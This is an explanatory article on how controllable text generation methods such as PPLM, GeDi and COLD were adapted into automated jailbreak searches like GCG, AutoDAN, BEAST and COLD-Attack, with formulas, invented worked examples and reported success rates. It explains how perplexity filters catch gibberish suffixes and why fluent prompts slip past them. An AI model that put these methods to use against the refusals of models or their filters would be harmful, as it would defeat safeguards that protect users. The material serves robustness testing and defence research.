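# Controllable text generation methods used to search for adversarial prompts

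## How language models write text, and what an adversarial prompt is

Controllable text generation is a family of methods that make a language model produce text with a chosen property, such as a topic, a sentiment or a required word. An adversarial prompt is an input, found by search, that causes a model to make a plain mistake or behave in a way its developers tried to prevent. Around 2019, researchers began using controllable generation to find adversarial prompts, since a prompt that makes a model fail is also text with a chosen property. Both the methods and the prompts depend on how a language model assigns probabilities to text.

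### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer words are split into several, according to the notes for Columbia University's language processing course, *COMS 4705*. Given the tokens so far, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

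Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, a program picks one of the four words, adds it to the end and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding), which produces generic and repetitive prose. It can also draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling), which produces livelier prose but occasionally something odd.

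The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Take "The cat sat down", treat it as four tokens, and suppose that a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as an opening, "cat" 0.02 after that, "sat" 0.1 and "down" 0.5. (The numbers are invented.) The product is 0.0001. A longer sentence would almost always come out lower still, however natural it was, because each further token multiplies the total by something less than 1. Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

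perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

For the cat example, the four negative logarithms are 2.30, 3.91, 2.30 and 0.69. Their average is 2.30, and *e* to that power is 10. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. If we replace "down" with "algebra" and the model assigns that word a probability of 0.00005, the perplexity rises to 100. In a text of forty tokens, the same swap would raise the perplexity by only about a quarter if the other probabilities didn't change, so a little nonsense in a long message can be hard to detect from perplexity.

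Low perplexity means that a language model can predict a text well, and researchers use it as a rough stand-in for fluency. The value depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin recommend comparing perplexities only between models that share one. It also depends on how much context the model sees. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports perplexities of 19.44 and 16.44 for the same model (the large version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019) on the same text, depending on how the program splits it up. Perplexity also doesn't measure meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1044.97 for "This film is goodd", so the typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does.

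### Gradients with respect to a token

Each token first becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learned during training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and a last component turns the result into logits. The stack has from 12 to 96 or more layers, according to *Transformers*, another chapter of the same textbook. Every step is differentiable, so a computer can calculate a gradient, which gives, for each input number, how fast a chosen output quantity would change if that number changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, while prompt search keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input.

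A token cannot be changed slightly, since the vocabulary has nothing a small step from "cat" towards "dog". The gradient is therefore not well defined on discrete text, as Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) point out in *COLD Decoding*. The usual solution is to write each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings picks out the right embedding, so the model's output becomes a smooth function of the vector and has a gradient. The gradient has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, which estimates how the output would change if a little of the vector's weight shifted to that token.

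The estimate is often wrong because it extrapolates linearly from the current token, and a swap moves far from that token. The gradient is therefore only a rough guide to which tokens are worth trying.

### What controllable generation was for

By default, a language model continues a prompt with probable text, but people often want text with particular properties. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as adding a condition C to every factor of the product above, so that each token's probability becomes p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, C), while keeping the text fluent, helpful and varied. These qualities matter as much as meeting the condition. A system asked about growing tomatoes could answer "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", one of the survey's examples, which is on topic but ungrammatical.

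Some conditions are hard, meaning the text either meets them or does not. The standard example is a required keyword. Others, such as a cheerful tone, can be met to varying degrees. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards seven topics and towards positive or negative sentiment, and also used their method to make toxic output less likely. Starting from the words "The potato", the model wrote a family recipe for potato chips when steered towards positive sentiment, and a warning about what potatoes do to the immune system when steered towards negative sentiment. Qin and colleagues worked on required keywords and on filling in the middle of a story to fit an ending already written.

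The direct way to get such control is to train the language model for it. CTRL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion parameters, learned more than fifty control codes, but its developers had to choose the codes before training. Qin and colleagues add that collecting labelled examples for every combination of constraints is expensive, and that training may not be feasible for models on the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model when it appeared in 2020. Dathathri and colleagues instead left the language model unchanged and attached a small attribute model, which scores how strongly a text has the wanted property. Their attribute model had about a thousand parameters per attribute, or none when it was just a list of words.

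These reasons also apply to robustness testing, perhaps more strongly. A tester looking for a new kind of failure would like to change a scoring function and start again the same day. Retraining the model under test would defeat the purpose, because the tester would then be testing a different model.

### Adversarial prompts, victims and access

The victim model is the model that a tester tries to make fail. The earliest victims in this literature were classifiers. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* includes a case where changing one letter of "likes" altered a classifier's judgement of how two sentences relate, although a person would have overlooked the change. For chatbots, an adversarial prompt is usually one that gets the model to comply with a request its developers trained it to decline. People were already writing such prompts, called jailbreaks,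 by hand. The methods in this literature find them automatically, often using a language model, called the generator, to propose the words. The generator and the victim can be the same model.

How a search can work depends on how much access the searcher has to the victim model. White-box access means access to the model's weights, and so to its gradients. Black-box access means access only to its outputs, which are the text of the reply and sometimes a few token probabilities. When a defence surrounds the model, the terms cover the defence too. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) use "gray-box" for the case in which the attacker lacks key parts of the system, such as the weights of the chatbot or of a detector, and they think this is the realistic case to defend against. They point out that someone who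 holds a model's weights could simply fine-tune the refusals away and wouldn't need an adversarial prompt. White-box search still helps testers measure how fragile a model is, and a prompt found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one, an effect called transfer.

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the adversarial prompt worked. A person, a list of refusal phrases or another model may be used to decide whether it worked, and a rate means little unless the reader knows which. The rate also depends on both the prompt and the model attacked. Jain and colleagues tested prompts that a search had optimised on two open chatbots, Guanaco-7B and Vicuna-7B. The success rates were 0.96 and 0.79 on those two models, and 0.70, 0.12 and 0.04 on three others of similar size.

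### The target response

A search for adversarial prompts needs a numerical score to improve at each step. Whether the model misbehaved is a poor score because checking it requires generating and judging a full reply, the answer is usually no until the very end of the search, and a yes-or-no result has no gradient.

Suppose a railway company's assistant has instructions to discuss timetables and nothing else, and a tester wants to know whether some prompt will get a poem about tomatoes out of it. The tester could pick one particular poem and search for a prompt that makes exactly that poem probable. But countless poems would count as a failure of the assistant, and the chosen one may be among the less likely. A prompt fitted to a single poem would also be no use for any other request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*,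 raise both objections to aiming at a complete answer, and aim at its first few words instead. This fixed opening is the target response. For the railway assistant it might be "Here is a poem about tomatoes:". The quantity to reduce, called the loss, is the negative log-probability of that opening given the prompt:

loss = −log p(target response | prompt)

The loss is 6.9 if the assistant would begin this way one time in a thousand, and 2.3 if it would do so one time in ten. The probability is calculated with the same product rule as before, and the gradient with the method described above. This approach assumes that a model that has begun to comply will keep complying, since each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next.

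The opening is only a proxy for the behaviour, so a model can start agreeably and then decline. The search can also find a prompt that makes the opening likely without eliciting the behaviour. Zou and colleagues observe that if the target were just an agreeable first word, a prompt that changed the subject to an innocent request would also raise its probability, so their target repeats the substance of the original request. Even with this target, a low loss does not guarantee a successful attack.

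### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues built greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) on this loss, and it became the usual point of comparison for later work. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a block of tokens, which it improves through repeated small changes. In each round, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every position in the block and uses it to list promising replacement tokens. It then runs the victim model forward on a random selection of these replacements to measure the true loss, and keeps the single best swap.

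A made-up round shows why the second stage is there. Suppose the loss is 2.0 and, based on the gradient, swapping in "lamp" at one position should lower it to 1.0 and "green" to 1.5. The forward passes show that the actual losses are 2.3 and 1.8, so GCG picks "green". The gradient ranked the two tokens in the wrong order, but it narrowed tens of thousands of possible tokens to a handful that the program had enough compute to check.

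All of GCG's components already existed. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also used gradients to suggest token swaps and forward passes to check them, but it chose one position in advance at each step, while GCG considers all positions together. When the task was to make Vicuna-7B output an exact given string, GCG succeeded in 88 cases out of 100 and AutoPrompt in 25. Two other optimisers, which work on continuous versions of the text and then convert back to tokens, never succeeded. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than comparable attacks on image classifiers.

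GCG appends gibberish to a request: word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code in an order no person would write. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) attributes this to the loss, which does not reward fluency. The search picks whichever token lowers the loss most, and out of tens of thousands of tokens, that one seldom reads well.

This makes the output easy to spot. A perplexity filter flags any incoming prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues tested this filter and a windowed version, which scores short stretches of the prompt separately so that ordinary text in a long request doesn't lower the score of a short burst of nonsense. The filters stopped nearly all of GCG's prompts, but also some innocent ones. They don't catch adversarial prompts that read like normal writing, so *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against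 Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) expects a perplexity filter to work only against attacks whose text people cannot interpret.

If a model behind a perplexity filter withstands GCG, that may show only that it withstands gibberish. Jain and colleagues added a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's loss, but as they increased the penalty's weight, the attack soon became less effective than the request with nothing appended. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. GCG swaps tokens inside a block of fixed length, which suits images because changing one pixel barely alters the scene, but changing an early word can disrupt the meaning of everything after it. The number of tokens that make acceptable English also varies by position, with many possible after "by" but perhaps only one after the first half of a long word.

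Dathathri and colleagues met the same difficulty in controllable generation. They warned that steering text only towards an attribute quickly produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" as the output drifts towards text to which the language model assigns low probability. They prevented this by tying every step to the probabilities of the unmodified model, and a search for readable adversarial prompts could reuse this method directly.

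## Stating an attack as one more constraint on generated text

Dathathri and colleagues tied the wanted attribute to the language model's own probabilities through Bayes' rule. Let x be a text and a the wanted property. The language model supplies p(x), the probability of the text, and the attribute model supplies p(a | x), the probability that this text has the property. Their product scores x as a text with that property:

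p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The full rule also divides by p(a), the overall probability that the model's text has the property, but p(a) is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect which of two texts scores higher.

Dathathri and colleagues took the formula they use to steer language models from Plug & Play Generative Networks, a 2017 system that paired an image generator with a separate classifier. They add that some translation systems use the same formula to rank candidate sentences, following Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of noisy channels.

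Most methods also put a weight w on the second factor:

score(x) = p(x) × p(a | x)ʷ

or, in logarithms, log p(x) + w × log p(a | x). A weight of 0 gives back the plain language model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a weight above 1 to push text harder towards the wanted class. At any weight other than 1 the score stops being the probability that Bayes' rule defines, and becomes a quantity that someone has tuned.

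The formula can also include several constraints. *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) multiplies p(x) by one score per constraint. The score for a hard constraint is 1 or 0, while the score for a soft one, such as closeness in meaning, can fall in between.

A program can maximise the score, by looking for the single highest-scoring text, or sample, by drawing texts with probability proportional to their scores. Exact sampling would require adding up the scores of every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Comparing the probabilities of two texts is much easier, because the total cancels when one is divided by the other. Miao and colleagues built their method on such comparisons. Much of the difference between the methods is in how they avoid computing the total.

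### A worked example

Suppose that the railway company's assistant has instructions to answer in plain prose, and a tester wants to know which prompts get a reply in verse. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose also that the generator can write only three prompts. (The numbers are invented.)

| Prompt | p(text) | Chance of verse | Product (w = 1) | Product (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Tell me about the 9:15 to York." | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.0003 |
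| B: "Describe the 9:15 to York in a few lines." | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.0100 |
| C: "Describe the 9:15 to York in rhyming couplets." | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.0405 |

With a weight of 1, B scores highest by a narrow margin, though it is neither the likeliest prompt nor the most effective. With a weight of 2, which squares the second factor, C scores four times as high as the runner-up. C overtakes B at a weight of only about 1.07, and below about 0.45, A scores highest even though it almost never elicits verse. Two groups using the same formula and victim model could therefore report quite different prompts because they chose different weights.

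A sampler can return any of the three, with probabilities that depend on the weight. At a weight of 1, it would return A 13% of the time, B 46% and C 41%. At a weight of 2, the shares are about 1%, 20% and 80%.

Greedy coordinate gradient also fits the formula, with the target response as the property and the first factor, p(x), missing. Jain and colleagues tried adding a perplexity penalty, which restores p(x) apart from an adjustment for length. The attack then worked badly, so an attack needs both the right score and a search that can find texts that do well on both factors.

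### Attack success as one constraint among several

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, stated the link between attacks and controllable generation most directly. They describe controllable generation as the search for a text y that passes a list of yes-or-no tests:

find y such that cᵢ(y) = 1 for i = 1, …, m

For an attack, c₁ tests whether the prompt succeeds against the victim and c₂ tests whether it is fluent. Further constraints can require a sentiment, a keyword or similarity to another sentence. Without c₁, this is an ordinary controllable generation problem. Guo and colleagues conclude that existing controllable generation algorithms apply to attacks once modified to include c₁.

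To get gradients, they replace each test with an energy function, a penalty that is lower the better the text meets the constraint. The total energy is a weighted sum of these penalties. For attack success they use the loss from greedy coordinate gradient. If the fluency penalty is −log p(y), a total energy of λ₁ × (attack loss) + λ₂ × (fluency penalty) leads straight back to the shared formula, since

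e^(−energy) = p(y)^λ₂ × p(target response | y)^λ₁

and the ratio λ₁/λ₂ plays the part of w. (Their actual fluency penalty is a variant for soft sequences, in which each position holds scores for the whole vocabulary instead of one token.)

Guo and colleagues put the constraints on the prompt, and contrast this with an earlier view of attacks as a way of controlling the victim model's output. Their approach lets the same method generate several kinds of prompt: a fluent continuation of the user's request, a paraphrase that keeps the request's meaning, or a passage that reads naturally between the request and a further instruction.

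Describing attacks as a search under constraints predates 2024. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) did so for attacks on text classifiers. It kept the search process of TextFooler, a well-known attack, but enforced the constraints on the attack's output more strictly, and the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. It also found that TextFooler's reported advantage over a rival attack came from more lenient constraints. A success rate is therefore very hard to interpret without knowing the constraints and how strictly they were applied.

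### Where the analogy strains

A sentiment classifier scores a text directly, but a chatbot's misbehaviour appears in its reply, so p(a | x) is an average over all the replies the victim might give to x. *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) defines success as the expected mark from a judge that gives each sampled response 0 or 1. This definition doesn't reward readable prompts. *VERA* (2025) starts with both factors, but p(a | x) proved hard to compute, so it uses a judge's score for a response the victim actually produced instead.

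Measuring a prompt's success by sampling replies is noisy. Prompt B gets verse one time in five, yet ten sampled replies would contain no verse about 11% of the time. Using a target response removes this noise because a program can calculate its probability exactly, though the target is only a proxy. The problem hardly arises when the victim is a classifier, because one run gives the probability of the wrong label. The analogy is therefore closer for the early attacks on classifiers than for attacks on chatbots.

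Training widens the gap, because developers train chatbots to refuse, concentrating on the requests people are likely to type, whereas nobody trains a sentiment classifier to make cheerful text hard to find. This tends to make the two factors conflict, as in the table, where the most likely prompt is the least effective. Guo and colleagues sent 50 requests to four open chatbots with no adversarial text added, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The requests succeeded 30% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 26% on Guanaco-7B, but only 4% on Mistral-7B and on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The baseline for an attack's success rate on Vicuna is therefore 30%, not zero. Developers can also retrain a victim model once they have seen the prompts, which changes the second factor.

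If a classifier scores a generated text as cheerful but readers find it gloomy, the text is a failure for someone trying to steer generation but a useful find for someone testing the classifier. When the target is a chatbot, scoring errors are a problem again, because a search that relies on a judge's score can turn up replies that the judge wrongly marks as successes.

A tester needs only one working prompt to prove that a victim can fail, whereas someone who generates film reviews wants a range of typical ones and would have no use for a system that kept repeating one excellent review. Trying the same prompt several times also raises the chance of at least one success. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, generated five replies for each prompt when they measured success. If one reply in verse out of five were enough to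 count as a success, prompt B's rate would rise from 20% to 67%, and prompt A's from 2% to nearly 10%.

A developer who wants to train a model against attacks, or to learn what kinds of prompt cause trouble, still needs a varied set of them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, treat the automated search for bad behaviour as a sampling problem for a similar reason. They warn that some reinforcement-learning methods settle on a few kinds of high-scoring text and miss the others, and they propose measurements that detect this. In their experiments, however, they sample the model's own undesirable output rather than prompts for another model, so the first difficulty above doesn't arise.

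### Which attacks borrowed from controllable generation

The earliest clear case of an attack method borrowing from controllable text generation uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes small edits to a sentence and accepts or rejects each one by comparing scores. Miao and colleagues used it in 2018 to write sentences with required keywords. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) replaced the keyword score with a classifier's probability for a wrong label. It cites the earlier paper, follows some of its settings and shares three authors with it.

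Constrained beam search came next. Beam search keeps several unfinished texts and extends the best of them, and from 2017 researchers in machine translation and related fields adapted it to force chosen words into the output. In *TOXIGEN*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) cite this work and use what they call a variant of constrained beam search to steer GPT-3 towards sentences that a toxic-language classifier would misjudge. In a footnote, they also compare their method to ones that guide a language model with a discriminator, such as GeDi.

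GeDi guided generation token by token in 2020 by adjusting the probability of each next token. AutoDAN, the 2023 attack by Zhu and colleagues, adds a weighted log-probability of the target response to the log-probability of each candidate token. This is the shared formula in logarithmic form, applied one token at a time. The AutoDAN paper traces its two-stage choice of tokens to AutoPrompt and greedy coordinate gradient, and it compares the way its two terms combine to a method for watermarking text. The December 2023 version cites CTRL, the model with control codes, but only for its penalty on repeated words. It does not cite GeDi or the plug-and-play method of Dathathri and colleagues.

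BEAST, an attack by Sadasivan and colleagues, is similar. It samples candidate tokens from the victim model's own probabilities and keeps the partial prompts with the lowest loss, so the sampling accounts for p(text) and the selection for the second factor. This closely resembles constrained beam search, but the paper's February 2024 version cites no work on constrained beam search or controllable generation. Its documented influences are other attacks. It cites AutoDAN and greedy coordinate gradient, and thanks AutoDAN's first author for his insights.

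Langevin sampling, which follows a gradient while adding random noise, is the clearest example of attack research borrowing from controllable generation. Qin and colleagues applied it to controllable generation in 2022 in their method COLD. Two years later, Guo and colleagues adapted COLD, keeping its name and adding an energy function for attack success.

A reference list shows only what authors chose to acknowledge, and people who work with language models could easily arrive at this formula on their own. So it is safest to say only that AutoDAN and BEAST resemble controllable generation in form, whereas the other three attacks derive from it. The distinction matters less to testers than to historians, because if token-by-token guidance has a known weakness, AutoDAN is likely to share it whether or not its authors had read the earlier papers.

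### Six questions for every method

The methods share a formula for scoring text but differ greatly in how they find text that scores high. Six questions cover the differences that matter for robustness testing.

1. What access does the method need? The question applies to the generator as well as to the victim. Hartvigsen and colleagues, for example, had to restrict the vocabulary to the 100 likeliest tokens at each step because of limits on what OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 disclosed.

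2. Can it score unfinished text? A method that writes from left to right has to judge a prompt before the prompt is complete. Suppose the generator has written "Describe the 9:15 to York in" and will continue with "detail" nine times in ten, with a 2% chance of verse, or with "couplets" one time in ten, with a 90% chance. The right score for the fragment is the average, about 11%. Zhao and colleagues point out that a real text has far too many continuations to average over, so methods have to approximate. Sending the fragment to the victim measures something else, namely how the victim answers a broken-off sentence. Scoring can also be slow. Krause and colleagues note that an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for every token in the vocabulary, at every step.

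3. Can it revise earlier words? A strictly left-to-right method is stuck with its opening. Miao and colleagues chose to edit whole sentences because required keywords are hard to place when the program can't go back. The same applies to a paraphrase, which has to match another sentence as a whole. Guo and colleagues credit their ability to handle paraphrases to the fact that COLD-Attack doesn't write one token after another.

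4. Does the output survive as ordinary text? A chatbot's users type characters, so a soft sequence is no use until discretisation turns it into tokens, and the score can get much worse in the process. Even a prompt made of real tokens can change, since the tokeniser may split the finished string differently from the way the search built it. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by storing the prompt as a string and splitting it afresh each time it grows.

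5. How many victim-model evaluations does it cost? Zhang and colleagues made a small number of calls to the victim one of their three design requirements, along with fluency and success. Counting calls also allows fairer comparisons than timing does. Guo and colleagues report minutes on one type of graphics processor and Sadasivan and colleagues report minutes on another, so a reader can't compare the two directly. The count still needs some care, because one run of a small classifier costs far less than a long reply from a chatbot.

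6. Does it yield one optimum or varied samples? In the railway example, a maximiser with a weight of 2 would return the request for rhyming couplets every time. A developer could fix that one prompt and never learn that "in a few lines" sometimes gets verse as well. A sampler would return the second prompt about one time in five.

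## Steering a model's activations with plug-and-play attribute models

Dathathri and colleagues' Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) applies the formula p(x) × p(a | x) during generation. It changes the generator's stored activations for the words written so far, without changing those words or the generator's weights, so that the next word is more likely to fit the attribute.

A transformer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at every layer. Later tokens depend on earlier ones only through these lists, which programs normally keep in memory to avoid recomputing them. Dathathri and colleagues call the full set of stored lists the history, H. A small change to H affects everything the model writes afterwards, and they compare making such changes to gradually reinterpreting the earlier text.

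### How PPLM chooses a token

PPLM goes through these steps for every token:

1. The generator runs on the text so far and produces probabilities for the next token.
2. The attribute model scores the text.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient of that score with respect to H.
4. The program adds a small step along the gradient to a correction, ΔH, which starts at zero. It repeats steps 1 to 4 between three and ten times.
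5. The generator runs once more with H + ΔH in place of H, and the program samples the next token from the new probabilities.

The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here α is the step size and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. When γ = 1, every step has length α, regardless of ‖g‖.

The simplest attribute model is a list of words. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability the generator assigns to those words as the next token. If "laboratory" has a probability of 0.01, "physics" 0.01 and "experiment" 0.02, the score is log 0.04, or about −3.2. Any change to H that makes these words more likely overall raises the score.

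For properties that a word list can't capture, Dathathri and colleagues trained a discriminator, a single-layer classifier whose input is the average of the generator's internal representations of the text. The discriminator has to score the text with the next token included, but picking that token would break the gradient. They therefore fed in a probability-weighted average of all possible next tokens, although this biases the estimate.

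### The two terms that protect fluency

The first protection is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the generator's original distribution for the next token and p̃ is the steered one, the divergence is

KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σ p̃(x) × log( p̃(x) / p(x) )

The KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the steered and original models is zero when the two agree. PPLM subtracts a small multiple of this divergence from the attribute score before taking the gradient, so each step balances raising the attribute score against staying close to the original model.

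The second protection acts only when the program samples the token. It mixes the two distributions by multiplication:

final probability ∝ p̃(x)^s × p(x)^(1−s)

Values of s between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. In an invented example, the original model follows "The train was" with "late" at probability 0.6, "full" at 0.399 and "laboratory" at 0.001, and steering towards science changes these to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. With s at 0.9, the final probabilities are about 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. The nonsensical "laboratory" is no longer the most likely word, but it still appears about a third of the time.

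### Control, fluency and speed

Dathathri and colleagues compared four ways of generating text with GPT-2, with or without steering and with or without choosing the best of ten samples by the attribute model's score. For topics, they generated 420 passages per variant from 20 openings and seven word lists. For sentiment, they generated 45 passages for each of two sentiments from 15 openings. Nine annotators compared passages in pairs without knowing which variant had produced them, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

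| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Plain, chosen from ten | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered, chosen from ten | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, steering accounts for nearly all of the gain. Without steering, GPT-2 rarely writes about a given topic, so ten samples seldom include a good one. For sentiment, picking the best of ten unsteered samples worked about as well as steering a single one, and the result read much better. A tester who finds that an elaborate search beats a single unsteered sample should therefore also compare the search with the best of ten unsteered samples, which requires no gradients.

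The sentiment results also show a weakness of perplexity as a measure of fluency. Steering a single sample lowered the annotators' fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, but average perplexity barely changed (42.1 before and 41.8 after).

In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) re-ran twelve control methods on the same prompts and scored the output with three classifiers. PPLM produced the right sentiment 73.8% of the time, against 92.6% for the best method. On the prompts from the original PPLM paper, it scored 82.2%, slightly above the 78.8% that Dathathri and colleagues had reported from a single classifier.

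Speed is a bigger problem. PPLM took 37.4 seconds per sample for sentiment control, while GeDi, which adjusts next-token probabilities directly, took 2.8 seconds on a larger model. PPLM took 11.7 seconds for topic control, which roughly matches the difference in settings in the original paper, where it used ten updates per token for sentiment and three for topics.

### When the push is too weak or too strong

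Dathathri and colleagues varied only the step size while steering GPT-2 towards science from the opening "The potato", for which their usual step size was 0.01. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the model wrote a plain encyclopaedia entry about an edible plant. At 0.01, it mentioned researchers from Johns Hopkins University. At 0.03, one sample was coherent and another became repetitive. At 0.05, the model wrote about one sentence and then repeated the word "experiment" indefinitely, and at 0.1 the repetition began within the first sentence.

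The text gets stuck repeating itself because the score increases every time a listed word appears, although a tester only needs the word to appear at least once. Lowering the step size reduces the repetition, as does leaving the activations H unchanged after the first twenty tokens. The usable range of step sizes is fairly narrow, though, because odd pairings of opening and topic needed two or three times the usual strength.

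Strongly steered text can also score well under the attribute model without having the intended attribute. When the topic was outer space and the opening was "The pizza", GPT-2 wrote about a restaurant's seating space and outdoor space.

In robustness testing, steering too weakly is more misleading than steering too strongly. Output that repeats "experiment" for a whole page is easy to spot, but a weakly steered generator writes ordinary prompts. The victim model handles these well, so the tester may conclude that it is robust.

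### Counterfactual test sentences for classifiers

The closest use of PPLM in robustness work is writing test sentences for classifiers. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes counterfactual generation as changing a text as little as possible so that a classifier puts it in a different class. According to *CREST* (2023), good counterfactuals change the label, make only small edits, and are fluent and varied.

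A counterfactual does not always expose an error. If "I am very disappointed with the service" becomes "I am very pleased with the service", a sentiment classifier should change its answer. The classifier has failed only if its answer no longer matches the sentence's meaning.

PPLM can't produce counterfactuals directly, because it continues an opening and has no mechanism for preserving an existing sentence. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2020) solves this in two stages with a system called GYC. GYC first finds a correction to H that makes GPT-2 reproduce the original sentence, one token at a time. It then adds a second correction towards the goal, with a term that rewards variety.

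GYC can also use scoring programs that accept only finished text, such as a tagger that labels place names. These programs don't have to be differentiable because GYC uses REINFORCE, which samples several sentences, scores each one, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

On Yelp reviews, 70% of GYC's sentences changed class, compared with 36% for PPLM with a word list. The two methods were about level on two other datasets (43% against 42%, and 72% against 75%). GYC's sentences stayed much closer to the originals on all three datasets, but this comparison favored GYC because PPLM had received only the first two words of each sentence. The paper counts changes of class as test failures, which overstates the evidence, because a separately trained classifier assigned the classes and many of the changes were presumably correct. Rebuilding the original sentence also takes a lot of computation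 when the sentence is long.

Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022) removed the rebuilding stage in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*. Their system, CASPer, steers BART, a model that learned to reproduce its input during training. CASPer adds a correction to BART's last hidden layer and penalises divergence from the unsteered BART. Because the unsteered model would return the input nearly unchanged, this penalty protects both fluency and content. Each sentence takes about 100 gradient steps.

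The experiments used Yelp reviews and IMDB film reviews. The goals were to turn negative reviews positive and to insert a place name. CASPer's output kept more of the original content than PPLM's, with similarity scores of 0.20 against 0.06 on Yelp and 0.23 against 0.05 on IMDB, but most methods that swap single words kept even more. CASPer also had the lowest perplexities, 3.44 and 2.80. These may be logarithms, since a perplexity of 3 would be extraordinarily low for a film review. The main results do not include how often the steering reached its goal.

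One published sample shows why that rate matters. The original review began by calling the film a "terrible misfortune" to watch. The steered version kept that phrase, then added that the film appeared in its full glory and that everyone agreed, and the classifier marked it as positive. Many readers would take it for sarcasm, so it is a doubtful counterfactual, but it may be a successful adversarial example against the classifier that steered it.

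Madaan and colleagues also used CASPer's output for retraining. They inserted place names into training reviews, kept the original labels, assuming that a place name shouldn't affect sentiment, and added the altered reviews to the training set of a simple sentiment classifier. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.0% on Yelp and from 90.1% to 91.2% on IMDB. They compared this only with training on the original data, so the gain might come partly from having more examples. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the classifier became less sensitive to place names.

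### Prompts for chatbots

Little published work uses PPLM itself to find prompts that make chatbots fail. The closest experiment in the original paper uses PPLM as a defence. Strings of words optimised by another group's search made GPT-2 produce toxic text 63.6% of the time, and Dathathri and colleagues reduced the rate to 4.6% by using PPLM to steer GPT-2 away from toxicity.

*Plug and Play Language Models* acknowledges that nearly the same mechanism could make a model more toxic. That would still not produce an adversarial prompt, because a user cannot enter a change to H as text. To find a prompt, PPLM has to steer the model that writes it, and the resulting text has to work on a victim model whose activations have not been modified.

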